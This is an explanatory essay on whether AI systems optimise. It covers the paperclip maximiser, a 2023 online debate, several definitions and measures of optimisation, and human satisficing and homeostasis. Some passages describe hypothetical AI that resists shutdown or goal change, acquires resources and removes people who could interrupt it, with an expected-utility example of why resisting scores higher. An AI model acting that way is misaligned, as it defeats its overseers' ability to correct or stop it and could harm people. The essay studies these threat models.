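# Whether AI systems optimise: the difference between running a program and pursuing a goal without limit

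## What is the dispute about?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, an optimiser is a system that steers towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. A route planner searches for shorter journeys, and a chess program steers the game towards positions it scores as winning. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but nobody finds these examples alarming. The dispute is about the extreme case of a machine that pursues one goal by every available means, however much it has already achieved. Some researchers treat that machine as a serious warning about where AI could lead. Others reply that nothing in the world behaves like it, that running a program differs from wanting something, or that nobody would manage to build one.

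*AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, summarises the more general worry behind the warning: an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity. The harm could be deliberate or accidental, and it could come from people misusing the system or from misalignment, a mismatch between the system's goals and those of its makers.

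### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. It imagines a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI begins by running a factory well, then acquires money to buy more factories and metal to make more clips. It stops its operators from switching it off, because that would mean fewer clips. Eventually it uses the atoms in human bodies to make paperclips, without hating anyone.

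A program is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. An agent, in the ordinary textbook sense, is something that acts towards a goal, which is an outcome that its actions serve. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For the paperclip maximiser, that number is the count of paperclips.

An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so the theory adds probabilities. An expected utility maximiser takes each action open to it, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

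EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The machine takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting the operators switch it off leaves the world with one million paperclips for certain, while resisting them has a one in a thousand chance of yielding ten billion and otherwise yields none. Resisting scores ten million and complying scores one million, so the machine resists. The operators' wishes don't affect the scores, because the utility function counts only paperclips. No number of paperclips is enough to make the machine stop, because a larger count always scores higher.

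A fanatical optimiser is a system that pursues one fixed goal by every available means and never reaches a point where it has done enough. The word "fanatical" suggests zeal, and people argued online about that suggestion in 2023.

### The exchange of 2023

In June 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak published *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* on the blog Windows on Theory and on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk. He discussed common comparisons for AI, including the parrot, the blurry image of the web, the genie and the alien species, and warned against relying too heavily on any of them. He thought the paperclip maximiser was a good metaphor for the scenario it describes, but considered that scenario unlikely.

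Barak objected to the imagined machine's single-mindedness. It pursues its goal "with such fanaticism" that it cannot spare any resources, and the whole galaxy is too small for it to share with humans. He doubted that highly intelligent entities would behave like that. People have learned to diversify their investments and to take precautions against dangers they do not fully understand, and he expected intelligent machines to learn the same. He thought using up humanity's atoms for paperclips was comparable to burning all the earth's fossil fuels for energy. He also leaned towards the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, with several competing goals and no dominant one.

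Richard Kennaway, who describes himself as a computer scientist and applied mathematician, replied in the LessWrong thread under *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*. He wrote that words such as "fanatical" and "monomaniacally" commit the pathetic fallacy, the mistake of reading human feelings into inanimate things. He recalled an urban legend about a driver who attached a JATO to his car and died when it hit a cliff at tremendous speed. A JATO is a small solid-fuel rocket that helps heavy aeroplanes take off. Solid-fuel rockets have no off switch, so the rocket burned until its fuel was gone, without being fanatical about propelling itself or trying to kill or spare anyone in its path.

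Kennaway then applied the comparison to AI, saying that "The AI is its code." Everything the machine does is that code running, and the machine has no separate resolve to carry it out. For Kennaway, the danger is that if the code happens to be a utility maximiser, it will use every means available to maximise its measure of utility.

Barak replied that code that maximises a utility without any constraints did not strike him as very intelligent. He thought people might be able to write such programs if they really wanted to, but guessed that the programs would be "not very useful even before they become dangerous", as is usual with optimisers that overfit. (A system overfits when it is fitted so closely to its training data that it does worse on new cases.) Kennaway joked that such code would at least be very rational, then argued that calling utility maximisation unintelligent is another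 case of anthropomorphism. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, whether or not it deserves to be called "intelligent". He said the same of ChatGPT and of an imagined military drone that outdoes any human operator at finding its target, and argued that what matters is what such a system does and how it does it.

Barak did not contest this. He answered that his point was about usefulness, not the definition of intelligence, and compared an optimiser without constraints to a gun without a safety. Somebody may one day be able to build such an optimiser, he said, just as somebody could connect nuclear weapons to an automatic launcher today, but it does not follow that people will do anything so stupid.

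Kennaway and Barak disagreed less than their tone suggests. Kennaway's central claim is that if the code is a utility maximiser, it will maximise. Barak never denied this, but he doubted that anyone would have good reason to build a utility maximiser. A reader could accept everything Kennaway wrote about rockets and still agree with Barak that the paperclip scenario is improbable.

The rocket is also an imperfect stand-in for the paperclip maximiser. It shows that a thing can be deadly without malice, but its danger is that nothing that happens around it changes what it does. It hits a cliff in its path, and if it meets no obstacle it eventually runs out of fuel. The maximiser is dangerous because it adapts its actions to nearly everything. It would foresee the cliff and steer past it, and it would also foresee the operator reaching for the switch.

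Another commenter in the LessWrong thread agreed that "fanaticism" was too human a word, but said that it fits some humans anyway, since most transhumanists want to fill the reachable universe with flourishing conscious life and would not waste a single solar system. Barak took the variety of human objectives as evidence for his own side. The same commenter also questioned whether intelligence leads to moderation. Prudence is useful for almost any goal, so a powerful system may well contain some part that understands it without the system as a whole being wise about what it pursues. This seems a fair objection to the investment comparison. An investor who diversifies is being careful about the means to wealth, and a paperclip maximiser could be careful in the same way by spreading its factories over several continents.

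Another participant thought that Barak had misread the claim, which does not require a superintelligent machine to want only one thing. The machine might have many desires, as people do, and together they could still count as one complicated goal, described by one utility function. Barak answered a similar remark by saying that he doubted such a machine would pursue any goal, simple or complex, to the extreme. He argued that the future is hard to predict even for a superintelligence, so it makes sense not to exhaust a resource that it may need later. He accepted that an incoherent superintelligence could still endanger humanity, most probably if humans were a real threat to it.

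### Agents that do not exist, and computers that do not want

The complaint about single-mindedness had come up on LessWrong before, in a discussion of whether humans count as agents. One participant complained that when people on the forum wrote "agent", they usually had in mind a thing with one unbending aim that outweighs everything else. By that definition, the participant said, there are no agents and there shouldn't be any, so it would be better to use the word for humans as they are.

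The reply was that an idealised agent need not have a simple goal, because a utility function can be as subtle as one likes. Some utility function would perfectly fit every decision a person makes in a lifetime. The critic answered that if a random glitch two years from now made him act a little differently, his actions would match a slightly different function, and he would not care at all. A fanatical optimiser, by contrast, would resist a change to its goal, since the changed system would bring about less of what it now pursues. A function that an observer fits to somebody's behaviour afterwards need not be anything the person defends, or even knows about.

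In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow draws on the theory of computation to respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would destroy humanity. Fortnow does not doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on our destruction could succeed, but he objects to an earlier step in their argument. He says Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has no wants of its own, say that we can reason about it as though it did, and then treat it as something that acts in its own interest.

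Fortnow thinks of computing as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a device that follows simple instructions while reading input and using memory. Such a machine has no desires; "all it does is follow its instructions". But its behaviour can be very complex, and Rice's theorem shows that there is no general method for working out from a program's code what its output will be like. Fortnow warns that people mistake this opacity for a will. When AI seems to pursue goals, he says this comes from its training and is not evidence of independent agency. He worries more about malicious misuse and misplaced trust.

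One commenter under the post asked what convinced him that humans have this special independent agency, and suggested that following instructions at a low level could count as agency at a higher level of description. Another asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they do not, then computation can evidently produce things that at least strongly appear to have desires. A third mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims, and wondered whether the agent-like behaviour of language models calls for it. These replies show that "it only follows instructions" cannot by itself settle whether a computer wants anything, since a similar description may be true of people at the level of nerve cells, though they do not prove that any computer does.

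Fortnow, in his post, and Kennaway, in the 2023 thread, start from nearly the same premise, that a machine does only what its instructions make it do. Fortnow concludes that talk of hostile agents uses a metaphor instead of describing the mechanism, while Kennaway concludes that the mechanism can be lethal without any hostility. The premise is therefore of little help in choosing between them, and much depends on which instructions the machine has.

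### Four separate claims

The critics' side of this argument contains at least four claims, and people slide easily from one to another.

The claim that real systems are not fanatical is about behaviour, so observation can support or undermine it. The remark that no single-goal agents exist is one such claim, and it covers humans as well as machines. Barak's doubt about highly intelligent entities extends the claim to future systems, for which there is necessarily less evidence.

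When Kennaway says "The AI is its code", his argument requires only that no separate will decides how zealously to carry out the code. It does not require that a machine be literally nothing more than its program. A computer also draws current, warms the room and wears out, and its program need not mention any of this.

The claim that running a program is not pursuing a goal can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that running a program does not *by itself* amount to pursuing a goal, which is hard to deny. A payroll program that computes everyone's wages correctly does not have the goal of paying more people. The much stronger reading is that no running program ever pursues a goal, which is closer to Fortnow's view. The commenters who asked him about brains were attacking this stronger reading. Kennaway can easily accept the weaker one, since his "if" already limits his claim to a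 special class of programs.

One disputed claim is that a limitless maximiser cannot be built in practice. Barak thought that such a program would be of little use and that people need not be foolish enough to make it, but he allowed that they might be able to. Loosemore went further in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, dismissing such doomsday machines as logically incoherent designs. He suggested that an AI built that way would most likely detect the incoherence and modify itself into something more stable and probably safer. A reader of Barak's post questioned whether an over-optimiser would ever be self-aware enough to improve itself into a runaway intelligence.

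People often treat evidence for one of these four claims as evidence for another, though each can be true or false without the others. Even if every AI system in use today had moderate aims, somebody might build an immoderate one next year, and even if running a payroll program is not pursuing a goal, running some other program might be. The heat from a processor has no bearing on whether its program compares outcomes, and a machine that was nothing but its program could be a pocket calculator or a paperclip maximiser. The closest connection is between whether a limitless maximiser can be built and whether one exists, because if nobody can build one, then no machine that people have built is one. Even then, a human being, whom no engineer built, could be a fanatic, as the commenter on transhumanists maintained.

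## What does it mean to say that a system optimises?

Kennaway's warning applies only to programs that maximise a utility, so applying it means first deciding which programs those are. Researchers have not agreed on a test. According to the research wiki page *Defining optimization*, people tend to think they can recognise optimisation but struggle to define it. The proposed definitions classify even simple devices differently, partly because some concern the calculation inside a system and others its effects on the world.

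### Solving a problem and steering the surroundings

In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse separated two meanings of the word that he thought writers on AI risk had confused. An optimizer_1 is a system that solves a computational optimisation problem. One of his examples is a linear program solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function subject to linear constraints. A factory manager might use one to work out which mix of products earns most from a limited stock of steel. Another of Skalse's examples is gradient descent, which improves a numerical answer by repeatedly stepping in the direction that reduces the error fastest. An optimizer_2 is a system that pushes its environment in a particular direction. Humans are optimizers in this sense because we reliably change our surroundings as we intend.

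A system can run an optimisation algorithm without steering its environment, or the reverse. Suppose somebody wires a linear program solver to a robot so that its output controls the motors. Unless the wiring is especially ingenious, we have no reason to expect the robot to steer the world towards any particular outcome. Skalse's opposite example is a simple reinforcement learning agent that stores, in a table, how well each action has worked in each situation. After enough training it steers its environment quite systematically, but in his view it runs no internal optimisation algorithm, because it only looks up what to do.

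Skalse used the distinction to criticise a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about "tool AI", software that people use as an instrument rather than an independent agent. Bostrom imagined a program whose search method is so sophisticated that it plans its own search. It might find a plan that begins with getting more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it. Skalse objected that this argument begins with a strong optimizer_1 and ends with an optimizer_2, without explaining the step between them. A program may run a very powerful search and still not select its output for its effect on the world.

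One commenter under the post agreed that a solver will not generally rewrite itself into an optimizer_2, but pointed out that training could change it from outside, so that a model is an optimizer_1 early in training and an optimizer_2 later. Skalse accepted this. Another commenter thought the difference might lie in what the system knows about its environment. If somebody encoded the workings of the world as a logic problem and asked an extremely powerful solver for the actions that achieve some goal, the solver would look like an optimizer_2. The same commenter leaned towards calling the solver an optimizer_1 if it only finds such plans and does not carry them out. In a separate dispute, others doubted that a solver can be separated from the physical computer that runs it.

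### Counting the size of the target

Skalse's labels sort systems into kinds, but they do not give an amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had earlier proposed a way to put a number on optimisation, using only the result. The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

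optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A system that reaches the single best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) has a smaller example, in which somebody achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. Each additional bit halves this fraction. If some outcomes are more likely than others when nobody is optimising, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes that are at least as good instead of counting them.

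Yudkowsky used logarithms because the fractions quickly become tiny. A person shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

One reader of his post objected that the number depends mostly on the size of the problem and doesn't reflect how many trials the process needed. Another compared a system that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest peak among many hills. If the two landscapes are the same size, both systems get the same score, though the second task seems harder. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the target, and that the effort needed to reach it depends on who is searching and how.

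A third reader made a statistical point that seems harder to answer. Suppose we know that any optimiser in some field would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. A high score rules out random selection, but there may be other explanations besides an optimiser.

### Bottle caps and livers

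In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) considered a family of definitions under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A cap screwed onto a bottle of water meets this definition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. Filan said that the cap is nevertheless only a rigid object, and that the optimiser was whoever designed it.

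Filan admitted that the lid does not refute Yudkowsky, who had added the condition that nothing simpler should explain the result. The lid's rigidity is a simpler explanation. So Filan also offered his liver as an example, which is too complicated to describe briefly. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine a liver that would make him much richer. By this test, his liver is optimising his bank balance. Filan thought it more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

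A commenter suggested that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and link the sensing to the acting so that some objective tends to rise. By this test, the lid is not an optimiser because it senses nothing and can do only one thing, and the liver does not optimise for money because it responds only to blood.

Filan hoped for a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that a programmer could detect optimisation by reading the code, without having to run it. A programmer might use training to select a controller that earns high reward, without realising that the controller searches for actions that score well by some other standard. That standard has matched the reward so far, but it might not after deployment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*,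 called the situation where a learned model is itself an optimiser "mesa-optimisation". In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew nobody had yet developed the definition he wanted.

He also found that the test can fail in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapted a kind of thought experiment from moral philosophy that aims to show that people can be responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise. A similar case for optimisation might be a chess engine that wins a game while a stronger engine stands ready to take over if it breaks down. Its side would have won without it, so the first engine made no difference to the result, even though it searched for winning moves throughout.

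One reader of the bottle cap post objected to the whole inquiry, arguing that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise things. The reader compared a bacterium, which moves towards more sugar, grows and divides, with a bubble in boiling water, which moves towards lower pressure, grows and splits. We call only the bacterium an agent, the reader argued, because we understand bubbles completely and can make them whenever we like. Filan answered that he can understand UCB, an algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, down to the physical level, and it still looks to him like an optimisation algorithm. This seems a good answer to the claim that optimisers exist only in the mind. If understanding a mechanism were enough to stop it from optimising, a chess program would be an optimiser to its users but not to the people who wrote it. An observer's knowledge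 may still affect how *useful* it is to describe something as an optimiser.

### Returning to the target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a whole, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, without singling out a part that does the optimising. Such a system tends to move from any starting point within a broad set, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

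His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, reducing (x² − 2)² step by step until x is close enough. If somebody pauses the program and changes its current estimate from 1.4142 to 1.7, the following steps bring the estimate back down, and given time the program prints the same answer as before. Most computer code would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A team of builders with a blueprint can also recover from interference. If somebody removes a wall overnight, they put it up again the next day. Rolling billiard balls don't recover in this way, so moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

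By this definition, the bottle cap does not make the bottle of water an optimising system. The water begins inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that escapes has no tendency to go back in. Flint said that the question of whether the liver optimises has no answer. It is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, because the liver is a necessary part of a larger optimising system, which consists of a person who works for money and the surrounding economy.

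For Flint, optimisation comes in degrees. A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push but stops at a barrier. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome the barrier. The robot also makes the system easy to redirect, because changing a few memory cells could make it carry the ball to the top, while no change that small to the valley would do the same. A tree can recover from damage as severe as a cut trunk, though no separate part of it directs the rest.

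The drawback of this definition is its breadth. *A new definition of optimizer* objects that a toaster left alone would qualify, because the bread ends up toasted or burnt however one arranges it. A rocket that burns until it runs out of fuel, such as the one in Kennaway's story, would also qualify, with an empty tank as its target. Flint could accept these cases, as he accepts the ball in the valley. But if toasters and builders both count as optimisers, calling a system an optimiser tells us little about how dangerous it is. We also need to know which disturbances it can overcome and how easily its target could change.

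### Describing behaviour by a goal

Dennett argues that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do, an approach he calls the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess engine cannot work through its code, but can predict that it will capture an undefended queen by assuming it is trying to win. The player can do this without deciding whether the engine has experiences, or desires in any deeper sense.

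Yudkowsky attached two conditions to taking this stance. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of events, even after we count the statement's own length. There must also be no better description that does without goals. If a coin always comes up heads, "the coin wants to come up heads" adds nothing to "the coin always comes up heads". Talk of goals is most useful when we cannot predict the intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final result. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human brains as we predict the moving parts of a machine. Filan considered this dependence a defect, because a programmer with the source code can compute the program's behaviour mechanically and would have no reason to call it an optimiser. Yet the programmer is the person who most needs to know whether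 it is one.

It may seem that we could settle the matter by looking for a utility function that the system's behaviour maximises. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explained why finding one proves nothing. A policy is a rule that says which action a system takes after each possible history of events. For any policy whatever, define this utility function:

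U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 on U at every step by doing what it does, and any other behaviour would score less, so it maximises U. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and a system that follows a list of actions drawn at random.

But nobody can write down this function without already knowing the behaviour, so it doesn't help predict that behaviour. The same is true of the function that would fit every decision a person makes in a lifetime.

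Shah did not conclude that utility functions tell us nothing about machines. If a system calculates with an explicitly represented utility function, he would expect it to show goal-directed behaviour most of the time, because a function that somebody can write into a machine must be fairly simple. His argument concerns functions that an observer fits from outside. (He was answering a claim about coherence theorems, which are mathematical results about consistent choice, and whether those theorems apply to powerful AI is a further matter.)

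### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares two predictions of a system's behaviour, one based on the assumption that the system pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence, and the other on the assumption that it picks at random among its options.

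To obtain the first prediction, they take each level of expected utility that the system could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. "Most random" here means the policy with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the level of success. The result is a set of model policies that runs from hopeless to perfect, so the measure does not assume that only perfect agents have goals. The score comes from whichever model policy predicts the real behaviour best:

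MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

In this formula, π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function under consideration, and Π_U is the set of model policies. D is a decision, Pa_D is the set of circumstances it directly depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess does. E_π averages over what the system actually does, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

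Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also does so 80 per cent of the time, and its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is −0.50. The average for a random guess between the two directions is −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that picks its direction at random has a goal-directedness of 0.

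Shah's difficulty remains even when a goal is compared with chance, because his custom-made utility function predicts a fixed policy perfectly and so would give that policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend on a chosen set of variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, that excludes the system's own actions. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. A robot that twitches in a corner would have a perfect score for a goal about its own twitching, but a score of 0 for a goal about where the furniture stands, as long as it never moves the furniture.

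When nobody knows which goal to test, the method can score every utility function over the chosen variables and keep the highest score. For the cheese, there are effectively only three: preferring to get it, preferring not to get it, and being indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the intended goal also fell, even though the agent still played perfectly. Many policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The score stayed higher when they used the method to find the best-fitting goal, because the agent always headed for the nearest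 goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares alone.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could add a minus sign. A more serious limitation is that the score depends on which variables somebody chooses to measure. If nobody thought to include what a system aims at, its score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change when the system enters new surroundings, and calculating it may be impractical for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a low score does not show that the goal is absent.

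### A cap, a thermostat, a chess engine and a coding agent

The definitions give different results when we apply them to the same four systems. The coding agent is a language model that can edit a program's files and run tests until they pass. Flint and Filan themselves judged whether the bottle cap optimises. For most of the other entries in the table, we apply the definitions to a typical example of each system.

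| Test | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Chess engine | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse: optimizer_1 | No | No, if it only compares the temperature with a setting | Yes | Depends on what the model computes internally |
| Skalse: optimizer_2 | No | Yes, in the room | Yes, on the board | Yes, in the files, if it usually succeeds |
| Yudkowsky: bits alone | Enormous | Few | Many | Many |
| Flint: return to a target | No | Yes | Yes, within the game | Yes, for damage it can repair |
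| Dennett: does a goal help prediction? | No | Slightly | Yes | Usually |
| Shah: does some utility function fit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | 0 if the cap has no options | High for temperature | High for winning | High for passing tests, if it usually succeeds |

The bottle cap shows how badly a score in bits can mislead on its own. Assume, crudely, that each molecule of water could equally well be inside or outside the bottle. Keeping one molecule inside then scores 1 bit, and half a litre of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, so the cap scores more than 10²⁵ bits. By comparison, a game engine scores about 20 bits for beating an opponent that a random player would beat once in a million games. The cap is clearly not the more impressive optimiser, but excluding it depends almost entirely on Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions.

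A similar problem affects MEG if we choose the options carelessly. A cap with only one option scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. But if somebody models the cap as able to stay on or come off, and it always stays on, it scores 0.69 for the goal of keeping water in the bottle, the same as the perfect mouse. The formula gives the modeller no way to check whether coming off was ever a real option.

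The definitions differ most on the thermostat. An ordinary one switches the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. It solves no optimisation problem, but it steers the temperature and corrects for an open window. If the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the thermostat always makes the switch that brings the room to the right temperature, its MEG for temperature is also 0.69. Saying that it "wants" the room to be 20 degrees does little to help predict its behaviour, since the switching rule is just as short.

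For the chess engine, the answers mostly agree, but each applies only within the game. The engine searches through possible moves and compares the resulting positions, so it is an optimizer_1. It steers the game, so it is an optimizer_2 with respect to the board. If an operator removes one of its pawns, it works towards a win from the new position. If the operator unplugs the computer, the engine does nothing to prevent it, because it can only move chess pieces and its search does not represent the plug.

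The coding agent is the hardest to classify because its behaviour doesn't show how it works. Suppose a colleague deletes a function while the agent is working, and the agent notices the failed test and writes the function again. It has returned to its target after a disturbance, as Flint's definition requires. It may have compared several plans and predicted their results, or it may have repeated what training reinforced in similar situations. One commenter under Skalse's post reserved the word "agent" for a system that searches over its own possible actions, and we cannot tell from the repaired function alone whether the coding agent does this.

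Its behaviour also doesn't show which goal to ascribe to it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative, because almost any fixed pattern of output would score highly. We have to look at the effects of the text, such as test results, and include the user's instructions among the variables, since the target changes with them. They also prove that if the agent's edits affect the user's satisfaction only through the test results, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the test results as towards satisfaction. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether passing the tests is its final goal or a means to one.

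### Optimising up to a point

None of these definitions requires a system to pursue its target without limit. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm enough. The square-root program leaves its loop once the slope of its function falls below one hundred-millionth. A commenter on Skalse's post made a similar point about SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such a solver satisfies as many conditions as it can, and stops once it has satisfied them all because it can do no better.

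The numerical measures also do not measure the scale of what a system does. A machine that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, whether it used a single battery or every power station in the country. The mouse gets its maximum score for walking one step to one piece of cheese, and taking more food afterwards would not raise its score for that choice. Shah's twitching robot is by construction a perfect expected utility maximiser, yet it will never acquire anything. The paperclip maximiser fits the same mathematical description. The two differ in what the utility function counts and in whether the machine works out how to get more of it.

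The definitions still allow an optimising system to pursue a goal without limit. Flint observed that a person working to make money has no fixed target configuration, because a higher bank balance always counts as further progress. Resisting interference is a separate property, which Skalse illustrated with two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly, while the other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. He noted that the first might be the better solver.

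## Do humans pursue any goal without limit?

Critics of the paperclip scenario often point to humans, the most familiar example of general intelligence. Very few people spend all their time and possessions on one goal, though we might expect more to do so if intelligence led to fanaticism. But people stop pursuing a goal for different reasons, and these have different implications for machines. Someone who leaves work at six may have earned enough, may be tired, or may think another hour isn't worth the pay.

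### Good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) argued that people cannot maximise, because they have neither the information nor the computing power to know every option, predict the results of each and rank them all. Simon proposed that they instead set an aspiration level, the lowest result they would accept, and take the first option that reaches it. For example, somebody selling a house settles on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it, without working out whether a better one might come later. Simon soon named this "satisficing".

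An aspiration level tends to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when the search keeps failing. A seller with many buyers, for example, will hold out for a higher price. A satisficer who keeps succeeding may therefore keep wanting more. Simon's explanation also rests on the limits of human knowledge and calculation. A machine that can search with little computation has less reason to settle early, although in most practical problems no computer can examine every option.

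### Needs that switch off

Other human goals have a stopping point that does not depend on how hard it is to search. In homeostasis, a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. A hungry person looks for food, eats, and then loses interest in it.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, described this mechanism mathematically. They represent the state of the body as a list of numbers, H, with one number for each regulated variable. The ideal state, or setpoint, is H*. The drive is the distance between the two:

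D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The parameters n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as the body moves away from its setpoint. If an outcome such as a meal changes the state by an amount K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

If n is 4, m is 2 and only blood sugar matters, the drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint. An animal 10 units short has a drive of 100. A portion of food that supplies 5 units cuts the drive to 25, for a reward of 75. A second portion brings the drive to 0, for a reward of 25. A third portion of the same food takes the animal 5 units past its setpoint and raises the drive to 25 again, so the reward is −25 and eating is now a punishment.

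Animals can also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use to test their theory, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents that learned from the reward formula acquired the same response. Further evidence comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, whose response to the taste of salt depends on the animal's need for it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* explains this with the same theory.

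Keramati and Gutkin also prove that if an agent discounts later rewards, valuing them less than sooner ones, it maximises total reward by minimising total deviation from the setpoint. The result depends on discounting because each reward is a fall in drive. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal could starve for a week, then eat its way back to the setpoint, and get the same total reward as if it had eaten all along. With discounting, earlier falls in drive count for more, and the best path is the shortest one to the setpoint.

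A homeostatic animal can be a maximiser in the strict sense and still reach a point where it gains nothing from more food, because its drive cannot fall below zero. But this explains only the goals that have a setpoint, and nobody has found a setpoint in the body for money, fame or knowledge.

### When does a taxi driver go home?

Money is a useful test for that reason, and economists have spent almost thirty years testing it on taxi drivers. A New York driver typically leases a cab for a twelve-hour shift at a fixed fee, keeps the fares and can stop whenever he likes. A driver who wants the most money for his time should work longer on days when fares are plentiful and go home early when they are scarce. A driver with a daily income target does the opposite. If his target is $240, he works ten hours when he earns $24 an hour and eight when he earns $30.

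Economists test whether people work towards a fixed earnings target by measuring the wage elasticity of hours, which is roughly the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1 per cent. The elasticity is −1 for workers who stop exactly at their target, while standard theory predicts a positive number when the rise is temporary.

*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) examined three sets of drivers' records, the largest covering 1,044 shifts. In two of the three, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Among inexperienced drivers, the elasticity averaged about −1, meaning that hours fell by about 1% for each 1% rise in hourly earnings. This suggested that many drivers quit once they reached an earnings target, even though they could have earned the same money in fewer hours by working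 more on the good days.

These estimates are vulnerable to division bias. The hourly wage is the day's income divided by the day's hours, so a record that overstates the hours also understates the wage, which makes the two seem to move in opposite directions. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this by predicting each driver's wage from what other drivers earned that day, but they had few drivers to compare.

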